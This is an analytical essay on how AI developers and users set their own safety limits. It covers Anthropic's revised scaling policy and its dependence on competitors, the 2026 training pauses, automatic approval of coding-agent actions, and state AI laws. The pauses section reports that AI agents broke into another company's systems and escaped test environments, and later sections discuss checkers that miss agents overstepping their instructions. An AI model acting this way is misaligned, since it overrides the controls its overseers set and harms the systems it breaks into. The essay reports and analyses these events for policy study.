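Frontier developers still set most of their own safety limits, much as US brokers did before 2011. California's SB 53 largely lets them decide what their published frameworks contain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic also publishes a log of its revisions, so outsiders can see how one firm-chosen limit has changed over three years of competition.

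### A promise with an exception

The original version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. The company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which meant it would have to stop if it couldn't build them in time.

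Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for rivals. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. As Williams and Freund point out, this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

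Anthropic gave other reasons for some early changes. Version 2 allowed six months of improvements to a model before the next full evaluation, up from three, because the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its Level 3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic activated Level 3 for the first time that month, so the change may also have helped it meet the standard on time.

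### Version 3 and the fear of falling behind

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

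Version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause. It also reduced to a recommendation the security needed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3 dropped that threshold. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it still promises to keep its Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

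Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its starting point, from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals fell short to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters because developers know little about each other's safeguards. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones.

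Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had put the Level 3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. By its own account, then, it was responding to a race that it expected. In an assurance game, a firm that expects others to abandon restraint has enough reason to abandon its own. The SEC could only forecast that cautious brokers would give in and offer naked access, whereas Anthropic openly changed its promises because of what it expected rivals to do.

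### Three commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments.

| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and release until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
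| Rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying development and release until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

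When Anthropic is well ahead, a delay should lose it little business, because no rival offers an equally capable model. The commitment to match careful rivals resembles a strategy for the assurance game, but its condition is hard to meet, because one careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from it. If there were five relevant competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of showing that it was careful, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59%.

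Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where some rivals have weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it has not committed to doing so.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether a trigger has occurred. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the overall pace must rise, so a steady pace would not count even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

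In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under the July wording, a comparison with progress without AI does not determine whether the threshold has been met, even though this result sounds close to it. That wording may well be sensible, but it leaves discretion that a stock exchange does not have when a limit state has lasted 15 seconds.

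If a major part of Anthropic's case for a release is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also explain how Anthropic's safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it partly by arguing that the old promise distorted Anthropic's planning. If reaching a threshold means paying for very expensive safeguards or stopping work, a company has a reason to conclude that its models haven't reached it. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and either pausing, which might have put Anthropic behind, or using the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk that its own models added.

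This is a reasonable defence, but Anthropic still has an incentive to avoid calling a model highly capable, though probably a weaker one than before. That label can oblige the company to delay its work, and to commission an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report.

Their main criticism is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a believable warning because of the sacrifice involved. A report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high but defends the release will not have the same effect. They also note that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on safety. They are less alarmed than some other critics, partly because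 they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

The idea of adjusting safeguards to rivals predates Version 3. Ten months earlier, in April 2025, a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time.

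Under its own rule, OpenAI must meet several conditions before loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If two firms followed this rule, neither could start a race, because each could loosen only in response to the other and would have to remain the stricter of the two. However, if a third firm had very weak safeguards, both could loosen theirs almost to its level, provided they judged that the overall risk would barely change.

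Google DeepMind (2025) described security as a "collective-action problem" in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. According to the latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), some safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also accept security below its recommended level if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these provisions do not require the company to stay stricter than its rivals.

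These clauses rest on a different argument from the premise that looser limits win business. If a criminal can already get the same help from another company's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents little harm. A rival's looser limits therefore reduce the benefit of being careful, whether or not any customers leave. A broker could make the same argument against blocking a reckless order that another broker will accept. A common limit would help here too, because it would make each firm's caution more useful.

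A company whose policy permits it to loosen its safeguards has not necessarily done so. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their promises. But two months later, Google DeepMind's April 2026 update raised the security standard for models that criminals might misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, although the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

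### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. Over the next few months both companies slowed or stopped some of their work.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities |
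| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until further notice | The Hugging Face break-in and the concerns about Astra |
| By 2 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| By 26 September | OpenAI | Training, for a second time | Its agents had escaped a test environment again |
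| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of its next pretraining run, by at least six weeks | "a higher standard of safety" |

The Astra decision shows that a firm-chosen limit can bind. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model with critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

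The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. With the same number of chips, a rival that skipped this monitoring could run about six such experiments for every five OpenAI ran. These reported effects are much better evidence that caution slows a developer down than a general complaint about competition would be.

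OpenAI accepted these costs while it was under commercial pressure. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that some investors were disappointed. At least in this case, OpenAI slowed down, whereas some players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment may have taken more risks when they fell behind.

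However, the summer pauses were a fairly easy test of the second premise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon, and said the pause would affect later ones. Because Anthropic had also paused, neither company was likely to lose much ground to the other. Both had also just had accidents, which would have raised their estimates of the harm loose limits could do them (c in the two-firm game).

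Reputation may have mattered too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, suggested that the two companies were competing to appear attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

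His concern about ad hoc decisions soon looked justified. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's November decision is a harder case for the second premise, because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

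Besides delaying the release, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had completed an $81 billion share offering less than two weeks earlier. Its share price rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. But one morning's price is weak evidence, particularly as the company announced several other things at once and rumours were circulating that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

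Critics had also put pressure on Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A company may therefore tighten its limits to protect its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such pressures can produce a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the November delay is at least consistent with his claim.

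### Fourteen days or ninety

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends that the law require all frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, presented the difference between the two waiting periods as a sign of pressure from investors and the race between AI companies.

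A made-up example shows why a company might accept a long wait only if its rivals do too. Suppose building the next model would take 120 days with the current model's help, and a newly finished model would make the work twice as fast.

| Wait before using the new model | Days to build the next one | Days behind a rival with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| 14 days | 67 | 7 |
| 60 days | 90 | 30 |
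| 90 days | 105 | 45 |

With a 14-day wait, the company does 14 days of work at the old speed and the remaining 106 days' worth in 53 days. It falls a week behind a rival that doesn't wait, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would put it 30 to 45 days behind. It would lose that time again with every new model. If every developer waited equally long, none would fall behind by waiting.

The size of the gap therefore fits the competition explanation. But Anthropic had just postponed its next pretraining run by at least 42 days, so it can clearly accept a delay of that length. A long wait may be hard for a company to accept alone because it would be repeated.

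Other explanations are also plausible:

- The 14-day wait is a trial. Amodei says it may become longer, and a company might reasonably start with a short wait while it finds out what the rule disrupts.
- A short wait may achieve much of the purpose. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.
- The two rules may cover different models. The press reports describe Anthropic's wait as applying to any new advanced model, and the proposed law as applying only to a significantly more powerful one. If that wording is exact, a company that finished five models in a year, one of them much stronger than the rest, would wait 70 days in total under Anthropic's rule and 60 to 90 under the law.
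- A legal wait may need to be longer because outside testers would know less about a model than the company that built it.
- Amodei may have proposed a high number because he expects lawmakers to reduce it.

Pressure from critics is a good explanation for why Anthropic adopted a wait, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic chose a short one, since critics would have preferred a longer wait.

Competition is probably part of the reason for the gap, since Anthropic's policy does not commit it to adopting industry-wide measures without its rivals. Later events could provide better evidence. If Anthropic moves to 60 days while its rivals have no wait, competition probably did not keep it at 14, but the competition explanation will look much stronger if Anthropic moves only when a law binds everyone.

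### Which changes rivalry explains

The changes can be sorted by whether a developer with no competitors would have made them. Even without competitors, Anthropic would probably have replaced its fixed lists of safeguards, because it had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

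Feasibility was another problem that did not depend on rivals. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". But this doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company without competitors could have kept the promise and waited until the security existed, losing revenue but not being overtaken by a less careful developer. Rivalry explains this change better than any other in version 3. Anthropic also blamed slow government action, which is closely related to rivalry because a law binding its rivals would have made the promise safer to keep.

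The summer pauses had more immediate causes, namely accidents and test results. They show that developers sometimes pause despite pressure from competitors, at least when they have just seen their own models misbehave.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than what FIA's working group reported about brokers. The AI companies' documents describe the computing power, staff and time their limits require, but they don't identify customers who left for a developer with looser limits. Anthropic had the best-known promise to pause and still overtook OpenAI in revenue, though many things other than safety policy affect sales.

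Readers also can't tell from documents whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise under pressure, or how often Google DeepMind has relied on its rivals' weak safeguards when approving a release. Liu reported that some online commentators suspect "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a pause from a real safety pause.

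Even basic facts about a developer's safety work can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The wording of a policy can also be a poor guide to what a company does. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but by September it had stopped some of its training.

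## How much AI agents may do without human approval

The businesses and people who use AI agents also set limits, which they can change far more easily than a developer can rewrite its safety policy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's independence is a design decision, separate from its ability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every action.

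### The limits a user can set

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's service for outside developers. Users of such agents can set four main kinds of limit:

- Approval rules determine which actions need a person's permission. OpenAI's documentation says that its agent, Codex, can edit files in its working folder by itself but asks before editing files elsewhere. It always asks before an action that a connected tool labels as destructive.
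- Access limits determine which files, accounts and networks the agent can use. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a restricted workspace, or sandbox, in which the agent can read most files but can change only those in the open project and a temporary folder.
- Spending caps limit what the agent can pay for, including its own computing. A warning is weaker than a cap. Codex added one in July 2026 to prevent accidental overspending, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide*.
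- Run limits make the agent stop after a certain time or number of attempts. An optional feature in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) stops an agent after three rounds of work on a task.

Access limits and spending caps work automatically, like pre-trade checks, while an approval rule makes the agent wait for a person.

### Two firms with 1,000 refund requests

Suppose two retailers each receive 1,000 refund requests a day, and an AI agent decides them all. Firm A's staff review every decision before the money goes out. Firm B's staff review only refunds above $200. The example assumes that:

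- 950 requests are for $40 and 50 are for $600.
- The agent wrongly approves 2% of the requests of each size, and each mistake costs the firm the full refund.
- A review takes three minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, and the customer waits an hour for it.
- Reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes they see.

| Per day | Firm A: reviews everything | Firm B: reviews refunds above $200 | No reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
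| Staff time | 50 hours | 2.5 hours | None |
| Average delay | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | None |
| Staff cost | $1,500 | $75 | $0 |
| Expected loss from mistakes | $136 | $820 | $1,360 |
| Total cost | $1,636 | $895 | $1,360 |

Firm A pays $741 a day more than Firm B, and 950 of its customers wait an hour longer, so it has a strong reason to copy Firm B. Firm B has much less reason to drop its last 50 reviews, because doing so would save $75 a day in staff time but add $540 in mistaken refunds. Firm B will keep those reviews unless faster service for the 50 customers is worth at least $465 a day to it, or $9.30 per customer.

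Real reviewers may catch far fewer than 90% of mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% rejected the dangerous one. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the refund reviewers also caught 17% of mistakes in their first 50 reviews of the day and 5% after that. If each of Firm A's reviewers handled 160 requests, Firm A would lose $1,241 a day to mistakes and Firm B $1,258. Firm A would pay for 47.5 extra hours of work to save $17. Firm B would gain little from its reviews, which would prevent $102 of losses at a cost of $75.

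Firm B's threshold has the same weakness as a cap on the size of a single order. If a fault made the agent pay every $40 refund ten times, the extra payments would total $342,000 by the end of the day, and no reviewer would see them. A daily cap of $50,000 on unreviewed refunds, above the usual $38,000, would stop the agent after 125 requests.

### How much people let agents do

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

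Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, although experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks. Users who reached 750 sessions within the study's five months may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start.

The study also found that a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions taken through Anthropic's service for developers, though this figure is probably an overestimate. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

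Surveys do not show firms steadily loosening their limits on AI agents. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The surveys used separate, self-selected groups, and the August one had only 140 respondents. But the fall in the first share was just as clear among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%.

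Other firms have given agents considerable authority with little supervision. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

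### How vendors changed the default

In September 2025, GitHub announced better controls for automatic approval of commands in Microsoft's code editor, which organisations and individuals could switch on or off (GitHub, 2025). By March 2026, users could approve everything in advance by typing a short command into the chat (GitHub, 2026). The editor then added a mode called Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. In June, Microsoft described Autopilot as "enabled by default", but the permission level for new chats remained a separate setting, so the change seems to have made Autopilot available to everyone without making it the default for new chats.

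Other vendors replaced the human approver with a second AI system that checks risky actions. OpenAI released such a reviewer for Codex in April 2026 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to VibeCodeHQ, Cursor, a rival coding product, launched its own on 29 May and made it the default for new users.

Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first offered automatic checking as an optional preview, then made it the default in August 2026 for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large business customers still had to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project. The automatic checker judges the rest. After it blocks three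 actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with a person.

Not every change loosened the limits. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI finished removing "full-auto", a shortcut that let Codex run without approval prompts. OpenAI also retired the "untrusted" approval policy, according to *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026). Automatic checking is also a tighter limit for anyone who previously skipped approvals altogether, as users did in 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions.

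### Does rivalry explain the loosening?

Vendors sell autonomy as a way to get more work done. Trębacz and colleagues write that waiting for approval has "large productivity costs", and Anthropic says that business customers who use automatic checking submit about 25% more code changes. In its announcement, Anthropic also compares Claude Code's safety with Codex's, so vendors seem to be competing on the quality of their checks as well as on speed. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread started by Boudreaux, Cursor called a checkbox "an intentional nudge" after a customer complained that it had changed his approval setting.

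But higher output and deadlines are reasons to loosen limits even for a firm with no rivals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software workers and surveyed 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. Competition might have caused that deadline, but a manager at a public agency could also set one like it.

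Earned trust is another possible explanation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of those asked about permissions were more likely to grant one if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Trust can also fall, which might explain the VentureBeat results. Of the August respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% had seen a system pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. However, the surveys did not establish why firms had become more cautious.

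There is also good evidence of fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently object when a question seems worth reading. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some of the affected users had switched it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test also looks like fatigue, though 50 harmless prompts in a row would also give a person some reason to trust the agent.

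Finally, the automatic checks may have become good enough. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In an earlier evaluation, the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that this might be worse than careful manual approval. But if the checker outperforms a tired person, switching to it reduces human involvement without necessarily increasing harm.

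Users' fatigue with approval requests and better automatic checks together explain the new defaults at least as well as rivalry does. OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic all moved to automatic checking within a few months. They may have been copying each other, or AI models may have become good enough for the job. These explanations are compatible. A vendor might automate approvals because its users have stopped reading them, and do it sooner because a rival already has.

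None of the studies cited here separates rivalry from the other explanations. Better evidence could come from three kinds of comparison:

- To separate trust from fatigue, researchers could vary both the number of prompts and how often the agent makes mistakes. If trust matters most, people will become stricter after a mistake. If fatigue does, they will approve more as the prompts add up, even when the agent is unreliable.
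- To test the effect of better checks, a vendor could give an improved checker to randomly chosen customers and see whether they let agents do more than other customers do.
- To test rivalry, researchers could compare firms with the same agent and similar experience, some of which have competitors that recently loosened their limits. Vendors could also examine whether customers who left had moved to a product with fewer approvals.

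Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code activity logs with measures of productivity. Such data could help show how much work a firm loses by requiring approvals, but testing for rivalry would also require data about the firm's competitors.

### Why limits on high-stakes actions may survive

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where it needed no approval. The other 720 would each have required a person's permission under the old manual setting, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

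If each stop takes two minutes, 720 stops take 24 hours of a person's time and three take six minutes. A firm that dropped those last three would gain so little business that even a small expected cost from accidents would prevent a race, as in the two-firm game.

The time spent on approvals depends on which actions count as high-stakes. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, requiring approval for all of them would mean 80 stops in 10,000 actions, or 2 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. Stops cause longer delays when an agent works overnight and nobody answers until morning.

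Firms are more likely to drop a narrow limit if the harm falls on other people. If Firm B's mistaken $600 refunds came out of somebody else's account, dropping the reviews would save it $75 a day and cost it nothing. But because the saving is small, a modest fine or liability could outweigh it. Firms could also compete by raising the threshold for review. Firm B could raise its threshold from $200 to $1,000 and still say that a person reviews every large refund, although none of its refunds would be large enough to need a review.

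Anthropic opposes rules that would require human approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agents, so it benefits if such rules are never made, but the refund example supports its argument. A rule that made both retailers review everything would remove Firm A's disadvantage. But if their reviewers tired as quickly as Anthropic's testers, the rule would also make Firm B pay $1,425 a day in extra staff costs to prevent $17 of losses.

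## What a common limit on AI could measure and require

Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed many alternatives to a rule that people must approve every action an AI takes. One way to judge them is by the four features that make a US price band hard to undercut. The band sets the same public number for everyone, its trigger is mechanical, it covers almost every competitor, and outsiders can check compliance afterwards.

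### Why AI has no public price

The exchanges need share prices to have a number to broadcast, a trigger for pauses and a record to check. Trading produces these prices as a by-product. Buyers want a low price and sellers want a high one, so neither has much reason to agree to a false price, and both state it in dollars.

Training an AI model produces no number like a trade price of $93, which needs no interpretation. A model's abilities have no common unit, and the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and has good reason to keep the results from rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations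 were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings.

A common limit on AI therefore has to measure something else. The main candidates are the time since a developer finished a model, a person's approval of an action, and a model's performance on tests. The US state laws on frontier developers don't set a common value for any of these.

### State laws that leave the limits to developers

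California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. All three require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law also involves an oversight office, and Illinois's adds yearly audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

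The Illinois law still leaves developers considerable choice. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer's framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

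Each developer sets its own thresholds. One might add safeguards once a model can help a biology student with a single difficult step in making a weapon. Another might wait until the model can guide the student through the whole process, and both could comply. The audits don't change this. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that they check whether companies meet their own standards. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, which mostly requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them.

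These laws therefore create a common duty, like the SEC's rule for brokers, but developers can still compete over how strict their frameworks are. Audits may even give developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to test for 20 named dangers every month gives an auditor 240 chances a year to find a failure, far more than one that promises only "appropriate testing."

The state laws improve on the brokers' rule in one way, by requiring a developer to publish its framework, whereas a broker can keep its limits private. Rivals can therefore see when a developer loosens its framework. In an assurance game, that information can be enough to keep firms cautious. But the publication requirement would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since Anthropic published that change and its reasons anyway.

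The audits should make the published information more reliable. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The public, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive a summary and a redacted version of each audit.

However, the developer hires the auditor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many shaky securities received top grades. If developers can choose their auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient, which would recreate among them the developers' race to loosen limits. A regulator could reduce this danger by assigning the auditors.

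More states may adopt similar rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Such laws would extend the common duty to publish a framework but would not set a common numerical limit.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny.

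Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that found an audit inconvenient could leave the accord without breaking the law.

The accord may still be useful for negotiating a firmer agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing how to measure models' progress could help. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would stop companies from leaving, but under the same terms each company would still decide what its controls had to achieve.

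### Rules that count human approvals

A law can directly require a person's approval, the form of oversight that users of AI agents have been giving up. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. One bank might have staff examine every refused loan and another only a sample, and each could argue that it complied.

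The article sets a common minimum for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties, which now apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

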